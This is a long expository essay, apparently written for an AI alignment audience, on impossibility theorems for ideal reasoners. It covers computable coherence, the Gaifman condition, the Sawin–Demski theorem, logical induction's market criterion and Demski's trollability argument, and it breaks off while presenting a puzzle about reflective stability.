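# Impossibility theorems about ideal rationality, and how alignment theory should respond to them

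## What an impossibility theorem about rationality shows

An impossibility theorem about rationality is a proof that no reasoner, agent or procedure of a stated kind has every property on some list, even though a rational reasoner or agent should intuitively have each one. These properties are called requirements here, and "desiderata" in much of the literature. The best-known example comes from economics, where Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule of a very general sort meets a short list of conditions that each look harmless alone. Since the early 2010s, researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want, have proved or borrowed theorems of the same form. These theorems concern how an ideal reasoner would assign probabilities to mathematical claims, trust its own future judgement, combine many people's preferences, or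 let people switch it off.

### Why describe an ideal reasoner

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses chess to explain why ideal reasoning is worth studying even though nobody expects to build an ideal reasoner. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealized solution to chess, which is to draw the tree of all possible continuations and work backwards from the ends. The full tree is far too big to build, but a programmer who understands it knows what a practical chess program approximates and has some reason to trust its shortcuts. Soares and Fallenstein want the same kind of foundation for reasoning in general. They think testing alone is too weak a basis for trusting a system that may find strategies its makers never imagined. MIRI's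 *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) applies the idea to choice, arguing that a full description of the problem has to include a procedure that takes an environment and an agent inside it and picks out the best action open to that agent.

Not everyone finds this convincing. Alex Altair, who works on such questions, concedes in *Agent foundations* that the work is not ordinary mathematics, because it studies something in the world, or ordinary science, because it involves no experiments. Altair cites as a precedent Alan Turing, who worked out what computation is before anyone had built a general-purpose computer. A reply beneath the essay objects that this is a lucky case, because most elegant mathematics never applies to anything and computation may be unusual in how neatly it can be formalized. The critic adds that if a theory of agents doesn't describe humans or present AI systems,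 there is little reason to trust it about future ones. This objection is strong against positive theories of what agents are like, but weaker against a theorem of the form "no program can do this", which covers every program, including those not yet built. With such a theorem, the doubt is instead whether anyone should have wanted the listed properties in the first place.

Good reasoning has no definition like the one chess has for checkmate, so theorists usually start from a list instead. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes this method as writing down the properties a good reasoner intuitively should have, then looking for patterns and conflicts among them. The paper lists seventeen such properties.

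### Two old standards, for belief and for choice

Most of the lists start from coherence, which means obeying the laws of probability, including certainty in everything that follows logically from the accepted axioms. Write P(A) for the probability that a reasoner gives to the sentence A. P is coherent when three conditions hold:

1. If the axioms prove A, then P(A) = 1; if they refute A, then P(A) = 0.
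2. If the axioms prove that A implies B, then P(A) is no greater than P(B).
3. If the axioms rule out A and B both being true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Somebody who gives probability 0.3 to rain in Paris tomorrow and 0.2 to rain anywhere in France breaks the second condition.

The classic argument for coherence, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, uses a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that the agent finds individually acceptable but that together guarantee it a loss. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.6 to rain and also 0.6 to no rain. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.20 and pay exactly $1 in total, whether or not it rains.

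The matching standard for choice is expected utility, the average of an agent's utilities over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a day at the beach is worth 10 in sunshine and 0 in rain, and a museum is worth 6 either way, then at even odds of sun the beach has an expected utility of 5 and the agent should go to the museum. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that this rule follows from axioms about preferences between gambles. In outline there are four:

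- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

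Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when the agent ranks gambles by expected utility under some assignment of utilities. A betting argument supports these axioms too. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a cent for each swap to an option it prefers, and after three swaps it will hold what it started with and be three cents poorer.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's list of axioms succeeds because it is consistent and specifies exactly what sort of agent satisfies it. An impossibility theorem, by contrast, shows that no agent can satisfy every condition on a given list.

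### What a proof of inconsistency establishes

If three requirements for reasoners of a certain kind are proved inconsistent, then every reasoner of that kind violates at least one of them, but the proof doesn't show which. A reader who is sure of the first two will reject the third, but someone who is sure of the last two can use the same proof just as correctly to reject the first. Different reasoners can also violate different requirements. The grounds for rejecting one requirement rather than another have to come from outside the proof.

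The result also holds only in its stated setting. If the proof assumes that a reasoner assigns a probability to every sentence of some language, it does not apply to a reasoner that leaves most of them without a probability. A proof of inconsistency alone also leaves open whether the violations are everywhere or confined to unusual cases, because a requirement that begins "for every sentence" fails as soon as one sentence violates it.

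A good impossibility theorem also comes with a proof that removing any one requirement makes it possible to meet the rest. Without that proof, the list may include a requirement that plays no part in the conflict. For example, if we add the requirement that beliefs take up little storage to a list that is already inconsistent, dropping it again leaves the original conflict in place. To show that every requirement contributes to the conflict, a theorist constructs, for each one, an example that violates it and meets all the others. These examples also show what giving up each requirement would involve. Sometimes the only example that meets the others is absurd, so few people will want to give up that requirement even though doing so would remove the inconsistency.

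### A small theorem: no computable assignment is coherent

A conflict between two requirements illustrates all of this. The setting is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. They include rules for addition and multiplication, and the principle of induction: if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. PA proves some sentences, called its theorems, such as "there are infinitely many primes", and refutes others, such as "7 is even". Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that, if PA is consistent, it leaves still others undecided.

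Coherence with PA is hard for any reasoner with limited time. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. A finite calculation settles it, so PA either proves or refutes it. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, and by the second condition a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2. But a sensible person who has not done the calculation gives it a probability of about 10%, which makes them incoherent and open to a Dutch book. A bookie who has looked up the digit can sell them the ticket for ten cents if the claim is false, or buy it from them for ten cents if the claim is true, and cannot lose. Garrabrant and colleagues repeat the philosopher Ellery Eells's general point that, to be safe from such bets, a reasoner would have to know every logical fact that any bookie might know.

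With more computing power, a reasoner can work out the 87,653rd digit of pi. More power is no practical help with the googolth digit (a googol is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros). LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* uses this example and gives 0.5 as the natural probability that the digit is odd. The only obstacle to finding the digit is a shortage of time, because the digits of pi are computable, which means that some program works out any digit you ask for and always finishes. One might therefore hope that a program with unlimited time could be coherent about everything.

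It could not. Demski points out in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) that no computable assignment can meet even the first condition alone. The proof below adapts one from Aaronson's *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* (2011), which credits a similar argument in a 1967 textbook by Stephen Kleene. Assume that PA is consistent, and suppose that some program P always finishes and gives 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence. P may give any values to the undecided sentences.

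1. Use P to write a second program, Q. Given the text of any program M, Q forms the arithmetical sentence "M answers yes when run on its own text" and asks P for its probability. If the probability is above one half, Q answers no. Otherwise Q answers yes. Since P always finishes, so does Q.
2. Run Q on its own text. The sentence it forms is then "Q answers yes when run on its own text". Call this sentence S.
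3. Suppose P(S) is above one half. Then Q answers no. That run is a finite calculation, and PA can prove the result of any finite calculation, so PA refutes S. P should have given S probability 0.
4. Suppose instead that P(S) is one half or less. Then Q answers yes, PA proves S, and P should have given S probability 1.

Either way P is wrong about S, so no such P exists. (If P gives only approximate values, the same argument works, because a rough approximation is enough to tell 1 from 0.)

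Logicians call the theorems and the refutable sentences of PA computably inseparable, meaning that no computable set contains all of the theorems and none of the refutable sentences. This is stronger than the familiar point that no program can decide which sentences are theorems, because P fails even though it could treat the undecided sentences in any way.

Patching P does not help either. Someone could correct its value for S by hand, but the corrected program would have its own Q and its own troublesome sentence. Cheng (2022), in *Effective inseparability and some applications in meta-mathematics*, gives the general form. Suppose one program lists a set of sentences containing all the theorems, another lists a set containing all the refutable sentences, and the two sets do not overlap. A single fixed method computes, from any two such programs, a sentence that belongs to neither set. So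 every attempt to sort all sentences into two such sets fails on a sentence that one can compute in advance.

The impossibility depends on both requirements, since each can be met without the other. Assigning 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one is coherent but not computable. All three conditions hold because PA's axioms are true of the whole numbers and its rules of proof preserve truth, but no program can produce the values. Assigning one half to every sentence is computable but not coherent, and although a one-line program can do it, the output is worthless.

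The first escape requires a little less computing power than it seems to. In Aaronson's version of the problem, which he calls consistent guessing, the task is to answer yes for every program that would answer yes, no for every program that would answer no, and either for a program that runs forever. Taylor, in *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* (2024), notes that a hypothetical device able to tell whether any program ever stops would make consistent guessing trivial, and proves that a consistent guesser is not in general enough to tell which programs stop. A consistent guesser is enough, however, to build a coherent assignment. No program can achieve coherence with arithmetic, then, but achieving it takes less power than solving Turing's halting problem.

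### Four responses

A theorist's first option is to drop one requirement entirely so that the other can be met. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes this as a choice between an uncomputable distribution and an inconsistent one. Dropping computability leaves an ideal that no machine can run. An existing example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable model of an agent that weighs up every computable environment. If the theorist drops coherence instead, the result is a program whose beliefs conflict with arithmetic somewhere.

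Demski weakens the requirement of coherence with PA to coherence with a simpler logic, whose consequences a program can decide. Garrabrant and colleagues require full coherence only in the limit. Their program revises its probabilities forever, and the values they approach are coherent even though the probabilities on any given day are not. These limiting values are computably approximable, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to them, though there may be no program that can determine when a guess is final.

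Redescribing the problem means changing the model so that the theorem's assumptions no longer hold. The proof needed sentences about what programs do, which PA can express because it has both addition and multiplication. One such change is to limit the reasoner to the arithmetic of addition alone. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that every sentence in the language of this theory can be proved or disproved within it, and that a program can determine which. A computable assignment can then be perfectly coherent, but it covers only sentences in this more limited language.

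The last response is to keep every requirement and accept that some will be violated. On this view, coherence with PA and computability both remain correct standards, and the theorem shows that every actual reasoner fails to meet at least one of them. A program that gives S the wrong probability has made a mistake, even though every other program would also make a mistake about some other sentence. Soares and Fallenstein come close to this view when they say that limited reasoners can only approximate full coherence. Their limited reasoner considers any assignment of truth values that looks consistent so far and discards it upon finding a contradiction.

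## Learning universal laws with a computable prior

A program that revises its probabilities forever can be coherent in the limit, so the argument about P and Q does not rule it out. Such a program learns from proofs, but a good reasoner should also learn general laws from their instances, and that requirement brings back the conflict.

The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39. Someone who had checked those forty cases might feel fairly sure that it always gives a prime, but at n = 40 it gives 1681 = 41 × 41. The claim that every whole number is a sum of four squares (7 = 4 + 1 + 1 + 1, for example) is true, so someone who went on checking it forever would never find a counterexample, and it seems that their confidence should approach 1.

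### The Gaifman condition

A logical prior is an assignment of probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed a condition that ties the probability of a law to the probabilities of its instances. For every property A,

P(for every x, A(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(A(0) and A(1) and … and A(n)).

Coherence already requires that a law be no more probable than any batch of its instances, because the law implies them. Gaifman's condition also requires assigning zero probability to the case where every instance holds but the law fails.

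PA does not rule out that possibility, absurd as it sounds. Let C be the sentence "PA is consistent", or more fully "for every n, there is no proof of a contradiction from PA in n or fewer symbols". If C is true, PA proves each instance of it, because only finitely many proofs are that short and a finite calculation can check them all. But Gödel showed that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove C itself. So there are mathematical structures that satisfy all of PA's axioms and in which C is false. Besides 0, 1, 2 and so on, these structures contain "nonstandard" numbers larger than all of these, and any counterexample to C is nonstandard. A coherent reasoner may put some probability on such structures unless it also satisfies the Gaifman condition.

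Logicians classify sentences by how their quantifiers alternate, and two classes matter here. A Π1 sentence (read "pi-one") has the form "for every x, A(x)", where a program that always finishes can check A(x) for any given x. A single counterexample refutes such a sentence. The four-squares claim and C are both Π1. The Riemann hypothesis can also be put in Π1 form, and Garrabrant and colleagues used it in 2016 as an example of a conjecture with plenty of evidence and no proof.

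A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that A(x, y)", where a program can check A. "This program gives an answer on every input" is Π2. "There are infinitely many primes" is also Π2, because it amounts to "for every x there is a prime y larger than x". Checking cases can't refute a Π2 sentence, because even if a million values of y have failed for some x, the next may succeed.

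When a Π1 sentence is true, PA proves each of its instances, so a coherent reasoner gives every finite conjunction of them probability 1. For such a reasoner, the Gaifman condition on Π1 sentences is therefore equivalent to giving every true Π1 sentence probability 1.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that no program can learn every law of even a modest kind. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a project to find formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. In a simplified version of the argument, a forecaster is a program that reads the terms so far in a sequence of 0s and 1s and gives a probability that the next term is 1. If some program generates the sequence, we would like the forecaster to learn the pattern, at least well enough that from some point on it always gives the actual next term a probability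 above 1/2.

For any forecaster, there is a sequence on which this never happens. Each term is 0 if the forecaster, given the earlier terms, assigns 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise. The forecaster therefore never assigns the actual next term a probability above one half. A program can generate this sequence by running the forecaster, which is itself a program.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession forecasts the next term of a sequence of 0s and 1s. After n terms, m of them 1s, it gives the next term a probability of (m + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1. We can build a sequence that defeats this rule by always choosing the term it makes less probable, and choosing 1 when the two are tied. The probability of a 1 starts at one half, so the first term is 1. It then rises to two thirds, so the second term is 0, which returns it to one half. The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever,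 which is one of the simplest possible patterns. A more sophisticated forecaster can predict this alternation, but another sequence defeats that forecaster.

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 predictor avoids the problem because it is uncomputable. It gives weight to every computable hypothesis, and a program can only approximate its probabilities. This suggests a similar approach for logical priors, in which a program that can keep revising its estimates forever might learn every true law in the limit.

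### A prior that learns every law

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) look for a prior that agrees with ordinary deduction, learns from evidence by Bayes' theorem and can confirm universal hypotheses. They work with interpretations, which make every sentence of the language true or false, and especially with separating interpretations, in which any false law has a counterexample that the language can name. Nonstandard numbers alone can't make a law false in a separating interpretation, because no numeral names them.

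To build a prior of the right kind, we list all the sentences that are true in at least one separating interpretation, and pick one such interpretation for each. We give the first interpretation a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the interpretations in which it is true. This prior meets the Gaifman condition because, as instances of a law come in, every interpretation in which the law fails is eventually ruled out. It also gives every sentence on the list a positive probability, which matters because Bayes' theorem can never raise a probability of zero, however strong the evidence.

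Hutter and colleagues wanted to go further and give positive probability to every sentence that is true in some interpretation, but they show that the Gaifman condition rules this out. For example, if C is true, the condition requires it to have probability 1 given PA's axioms. Its negation must then have probability 0, even though the negation is consistent with PA.

No program can follow the recipe or even approximate the prior it produces. Once the prior gives PA's axioms probability 1, the Gaifman condition applies to sentences with any number of quantifiers. A law has probability 1 if all its instances do, and "there is an x such that A(x)" has probability 1 if any of its instances does. Starting from sentences that a program can check, it follows by induction on the number of quantifiers that every truth of arithmetic has probability 1 and every falsehood has probability 0. If a program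 could approximate the prior, a formula of arithmetic could pick out exactly the true sentences by describing those for which the program's guesses tend to 1. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no such formula exists.

### The Sawin–Demski theorem

This argument used the Gaifman condition at every level of complexity. A weaker condition requires only that the reasoner become certain of true Π1 sentences. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed at a workshop in July 2013 that a reasoner that does this and has "some plausible coherence properties" gives arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π2 sentences, according to the abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New report*.

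A version of the result needs only one coherence property. It has three assumptions:

- Approximability: for every sentence A, a program produces guesses P₁(A), P₂(A), P₃(A) and so on, each between 0 and 1, which converge to P(A).
- Certainty about true laws: P(A) = 1 for every true Π1 sentence A.
- Exclusion: if P(A) = 1 and PA proves that A and B are not both true, then P(B) = 0.

It follows that P gives probability 0 to some true Π2 sentence.

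1. Every false Π2 sentence has probability 0. If "for every x there is a y such that A(x, y)" is false, then for some number a no y works. In that case "for every y, not A(a, y)" is a true Π1 sentence. It has probability 1, and it excludes the Π2 sentence.
2. Gödel's method of letting a sentence refer to its own text yields a sentence B that is equivalent to "for every k there is an n larger than k such that Pₙ(B) is less than 1/k". A program can calculate Pₙ(B), so B is Π2.
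3. B is true exactly when the guesses about B keep coming arbitrarily close to 0. Since the guesses converge, B is true exactly when P(B) = 0.
4. If B were false, step 1 would give P(B) = 0, and B would be true after all. So B is true, and P(B) = 0.

B defeats a reasoner that revises forever, much as Putnam's sequence defeats a forecaster. B is also short whenever the reasoner's program is short, because it contains little besides that program.

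The three assumptions are consistent, since a program meets them if it gives each Π1 sentence probability 1 until it finds a counterexample, and gives everything else 0. Adding full coherence in the limit makes them contradictory, even if the target is lowered from certainty to a modest probability. The argument uses a large number k and a program Q that outputs a number from 1 to k. Q can use a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program ever stops. To check whether P's guesses about a sentence have nearly settled, Q uses the device on a program that searches for a later change and stops if it finds one.

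The sentences "Q answers 1" through "Q answers k" exclude one another, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and at least one is at most 1/k. Let Q find one whose probability is at most 2/k and give that answer. If the answer is 5, PA can prove "Q answers 5" from the device's correct reports that certain programs never stop, which together amount to a single true Π1 sentence. Since this Π1 sentence implies "Q answers 5", a coherent reasoner can't give the Π1 sentence a probability above 2/k.

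Because k can be arbitrarily large, every coherent and computably approximable reasoner ends up giving some true universal laws a probability close to zero, even though it becomes certain of each of their instances. Such a reasoner therefore cannot meet a requirement of even 1% confidence in every true law, let alone certainty.

A reasoner can have any two of the three properties. Assigning 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood is coherent and satisfies the Gaifman condition, but no program approximates this assignment. A program that believes every law until it finds a counterexample satisfies the Gaifman condition for Π1 sentences but is not coherent. The third option is to be computable and coherent in the limit without satisfying the Gaifman condition.

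### Seventeen requirements

Garrabrant and colleagues took this last option. From decades of earlier literature they had collected seventeen requirements, on which a good reasoner should:

1. produce its successive probabilities by a program;
2. approach coherent probabilities in the limit;
3. be roughly coherent before then, for example by not giving 100% to each of two claims that it knows to exclude each other;
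4. fall back on statistics where it has nothing better, as with the far-off digits of pi;
5. be calibrated, so that about 80% of the claims to which it gives 80% are true;
6. avoid settling on 0 or 1 without a proof;
7. give a positive probability to all the axioms of any consistent theory being true together, even if there are infinitely many, so long as a program can list them;
8. predict observations as well, given enough time, as Solomonoff's predictor;
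9. have conditional probabilities that roughly obey Bayes' theorem;
10. know what it knows;
11. expect its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones;
12. be safe in practice from Dutch books;
13. become certain of a true Π1 sentence as it sees all the instances;
14. run efficiently enough to be usable;
15. spend its effort on the claims that matter to the decision at hand;
16. give sensible answers about impossible suppositions, such as what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false;
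17. let old evidence count in favor of a new theory that explains it.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no reasoner can meet requirements 1, 2 and 13 together. They describe the Sawin–Demski theorem as a conflict between 1, 6, 13 and a very weak form of 2. Their algorithm meets the first twelve requirements but not 13. It also fails 14 and 15, because it is impractically slow and has no way to choose what to think about, not because of an impossibility theorem. They leave open how far it meets 16 and 17.

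### The market criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to meet only requirements 1 and 12, and then proved that 2 to 11 follow. They treated probabilities as prices. On day n the reasoner posts a price Pₙ(A) for every sentence A. It must buy or sell shares in A at that price, and each share is worth a dollar if A is true and nothing if A is false. A theorem prover works slowly in the background. By day n it might have listed every theorem with a PA proof of at most n characters.

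A trader is a program that bets against the market's prices. It takes the day number n and the price history as input and outputs orders to buy and sell. Its running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of n, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices. Without this continuity requirement, a trader could exploit a paradoxical sentence such as "the market prices this sentence below 50 cents". It would buy at any price below 50 cents, sell at any other, and profit whatever price the market chose. A trader whose orders change continuously from buying to selling must do nothing at some price in between, and the market can choose that price.

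PA neither proves nor refutes some sentences, so shares in them never pay out, but the definition of exploitation still needs a value for them. It therefore uses the value of a trader's holdings in each plausible world. A world is plausible on a given day if it marks every sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems listed so far true. The trader exploits the market if the values of its holdings, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

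Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks a bounded sum until the prover lists the theorem, and gains 50 cents every day after that. Traders can also profit from sentences that PA leaves undecided. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but doesn't prove either A or B on its own. If A trades at 20 cents and B at 30 cents, a trader can buy ten shares of each for $5. Once the prover lists "A or B", those shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

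A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader of this kind exploits it, and Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor. The criterion is a Dutch book condition for bookies with limited computing time. The market can lose money and still satisfy it, as long as no trader can make unlimited gains at limited risk.

A program can produce such a market. Each day, it adds more traders from a list of all traders to a single trading firm, giving each a budget so that no one trader can ruin the rest. Because the firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, there are always prices at which the firm can gain at most a tiny amount that day. The program searches for such prices and posts them. The limits on the firm's daily gains add up to a finite total, so the firm never exploits the market. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so no trader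 can.

The other requirements hold because a trader could exploit a market that broke them. If the price of a sentence swung up and down forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so every price converges. If the limits were incoherent, a trader could profit from the mismatch again and again. By the same reasoning, if an efficient program can write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, even when the theorem prover would take far longer to reach its proof. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

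### An unprovable law

For any computable function f, a logical inductor over PA assigns a probability on day n to the statement that PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols, and this probability tends to 1 as n grows. This holds however fast f grows, so it covers proof lengths that the inductor could never search. Each of these statements is an instance of C, but the inductor's limiting probability for C itself stays strictly below 1, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that it need not be high.

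The proof uses a trader who starts with one dollar and bets on the negation of C. The trader spends 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on, so the total cost never exceeds a dollar. If PA is consistent, it never refutes the negation of C, so on every day there is a plausible world in which all the shares pay. If the price fell to zero, the trader would buy infinitely many shares and exploit the market. The negation of C therefore keeps a positive price, and the price of C stays below 1.

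The same holds for every true law that PA cannot prove. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that the limiting probability of such a law is at most 1 − c/2^κ, where κ is the length of the shortest program that prints the law and c is a positive constant that is the same for all sentences. Requirements 6 and 13 therefore conflict, because an inductor that never reaches certainty without a proof cannot become certain of a true law that has no proof.

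### Many consequences from one criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues argue that their criterion captures part of what good reasoning is, because so many requirements follow from it. They compare it with the Dutch book condition, from which the laws of probability follow. The argument has some force, because different people had proposed these requirements over many years for different reasons. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reports that earlier work had achieved two of them individually but found it "difficult to get both at once". The criterion implies both without mentioning either, so it is unlikely to be arbitrary.

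But the number of requirements makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Several of them overlap: 7 strengthens 6, for instance, and 2 and 3 are both forms of coherence. The formal versions that follow from the criterion are also weaker than the plain-language ones, since they mostly concern what happens eventually. Someone could set every price on day 23 to zero, and the market would still be a logical inductor. No program can compute in advance how long the price of a given theorem will take to come close to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that people could disagree about how well the algorithm meets requirements that it satisfies only in the long run.

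A single criterion can also have many good consequences and still be useless. "Give 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood" yields coherence, calibration, safety from Dutch books and the Gaifman condition, but no program can follow it. The market criterion is impressive because it has many good consequences and a program can satisfy it.

None of this is a reason to drop requirement 13, however. The criterion implies both that a reasoner will be coherent in the limit and that it will violate the Gaifman condition. Someone who is confident of the Gaifman condition can therefore count the second implication against the criterion.

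### Whether to give up the Gaifman condition

The case for keeping it is serious, because science generalizes from instances. No physicist has measured every electron, yet physicists are extremely confident that all electrons have the same charge. A reasoner that is practically sure of every instance of C, but may still assign C itself a probability of 40%, seems to have missed something obvious.

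A defender of logical induction can reply that scientists test a law through its predictions, and the inductor gets these right. It comes to assign probability near 1 to any instances of a law that an efficient program can name, including ones far beyond what it could check. In the limit, it also predicts sequences of observations at least as well as Solomonoff's predictor, up to a constant factor. The probability it still assigns to C being false concerns nonstandard counterexamples, which PA cannot rule out and no calculation could find.

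This doesn't fully answer the objection, because people who assert C are talking about the ordinary numbers and have reasons to believe it beyond PA's theorems. But the inductor's doubt is easy to repair by conditioning on C, which has positive probability. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the result is a logical inductor for PA with C as an extra axiom. A reasoner that has given a true Π2 sentence probability 0 can't fix its error this way. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) write in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that conditioning dogmatic beliefs "can cause problems".

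The program that accepts every law until it finds a counterexample also does worse than a logical inductor on inconsistent theories. It treats such a theory as consistent until it finds the contradiction, which may be very late. A logical inductor learns to assign low probability to the consistency of these theories before finding the contradictions, so long as an efficient program can list the theories.

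The best reply, though, is that the success of science does not support the Gaifman condition as stated. Scientists have generalized well about the laws they happened to study, but the condition requires success on every true law, including laws constructed from the reasoner's own program to make the reasoner fail. If human reasoning is computable, the theorem applies to scientists too, and they either are not fully coherent or would doubt some true laws forever. A requirement to become confident of the kinds of law that turn up in practice might well be consistent with the other twelve, but we would have to define those kinds to state it.

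## Updating on proofs that arrive in any order

A logical inductor's probabilities converge, but it does not update them by Bayes' theorem, the textbook way to learn from evidence. A Bayesian reasoner starts with one assignment of probabilities, and when it learns that E is true, it changes the probability of every sentence A to P(A and E)/P(E). It seems natural to treat each newly proved theorem as E. No program can be coherent with PA at the start, but one might expect a program that keeps updating on theorems to settle on coherent beliefs eventually.

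Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that the program's probability for an undecided sentence may never settle. Someone who chooses which theorems to show the program can push that probability as close to 0 or 1 as they like, and back again, without showing it anything false.

### Halving the odds

The simplest version of the result, which Demski credits mainly to Garrabrant, covers any reasoner whose probabilities meet three conditions. First, a program can calculate them. Second, they are coherent under Boolean logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), although they may conflict with PA. Third, every theorem of PA has a nonzero probability, because the reasoner can't use Bayes' theorem to update on something with probability zero.

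Take any sentence x to which the reasoner gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and write P(t | x) for the probability of t given x. A manipulator who wants to lower the probability of x does the following:

1. Find a theorem t for which P(t | x) is at most one half. There must be one. If every theorem had a conditional probability above one half, every refutable sentence would have one below one half, because its negation is a theorem. The reasoner's own program would then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do. The manipulator can find t by going through the theorems one at a time.
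2. Show the reasoner a proof of "x implies t". PA proves this whatever x is, because PA proves t.
3. Let the reasoner update. "x implies t" is false only if x is true and t is false, so the update eliminates that case and no other. It removes at least half of the probability that x had, and none of the probability of "not x". The odds of x, which are P(x) divided by P(not x), fall by at least half.

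Suppose x starts at 50% and P(t | x) is exactly one half. Then "x and t" has 25%, "x and not t" has 25%, and "not x" has 50%. The update rules out "x and not t", which leaves odds of 25 to 50 for x, so its probability falls to one third. The reasoner still meets the three conditions, so some other theorem will lower x again in the same way. A second step takes the odds to 1 to 4, and after ten steps they are 1 to 1,024, a probability of less than 0.1%.

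To raise the probability of x, the manipulator uses the same method on "not x". Twenty steps take odds of 1 to 1,024 up to 1,024 to 1. If PA leaves x undecided, no proof ever stops this, and the probability of x can swing back and forth forever. Until a theorem's proof arrives, a manipulator can also make the reasoner almost certain that the theorem is false.

The threshold of one half affects only how quickly the probability of x falls. A commenter on a later, illustrated account of the problem gives an example in which "x and t" has probability 50%, "x and not t" has 30%, and "not x" has 20%. Although t is more likely than not given x, learning "x implies t" still lowers the probability of x from 80% to about 71%.

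Some of this is good reasoning. The Banach–Tarski theorem uses the axiom of choice, a standard axiom of set theory, to show that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. As Demski notes, someone who learns this may reasonably become less confident in the axiom. However, a computable reasoner never runs out of surprising consequences on either side of any open question. A Bayesian's beliefs after learning a finite set of theorems don't depend on the order in which it learned them, and if the manipulator later showed it t itself, "x implies t" would become redundant. But there are infinitely many theorems, so the manipulator can always find another implication to show first.

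### A theorem prover can do the same damage

Demski worries mainly about the reasoner's own theorem prover, not a malicious person. The prover supplies most of the reasoner's proofs, and if it happens to search in a bad order, it has the same effect as a manipulator.

*You can't beat a troll by predicting it* (2016), a follow-up, sketches an argument that a manipulator can find such an order without having more computing power than its target, contrary to what Demski first hoped. A fixed program goes through all the theorems t₁, t₂, t₃, … and shows the reasoner "x implies t₁", then "x implies t₂", and so on. After n steps, the odds of x are the original odds multiplied by P(t₁ and … and tₙ | x). This factor tends to zero for every computable reasoner of the kind described. If it did not, a program that drew sentences at random according to P would have a positive chance of producing a complete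 and consistent theory containing all of PA, which is impossible. So a single simple program defeats all of these reasoners without any information about them.

The reasoner cannot learn to foresee the theorems well enough to protect itself, even if it is much faster than this program and very good at predicting sequences. It could protect itself by proving the theorems first, since it would then have nothing to update on, but this doesn't help when its own prover produces the bad order.

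Other orders do less harm. A commenter on the original post suggested that the probability of x might fluctuate within a limited range if a proof of "not x implies t" always follows a proof of "x implies t". A reasoner that relied on this would need a rule for choosing what to prove next, whereas earlier work on logical priors had assumed little about the prover.

### The apparent clash with reflective stability

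The obvious solution is to update on proofs without Bayes' theorem, as logical induction does. Demski hesitated to do this because of an argument about reflective stability. An agent is reflectively stable if it doesn't want to change how it reasons or makes decisions.

The argument starts from a puzzle by Vladimir Slepnev, which Demski retells in *Naturalistic Logical Updates*. A very reliable predictor called Omega has committed to a plan that depends on the millionth binary digit of pi. If the digit is 0, Omega asks you for $100. If it is 1, Omega gives you $10,000 only if you would have paid the $100 had the digit been 0. Omega then tells you that the digit is 0 and asks for the money.

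Before you know the digit, being someone who pays has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). Once you know that the digit is 0, paying costs you $100 and gains you nothing. An agent that decides by its latest beliefs will refuse. Its earlier self, if it foresaw this, would want to stop it from learning the digit or acting on it.

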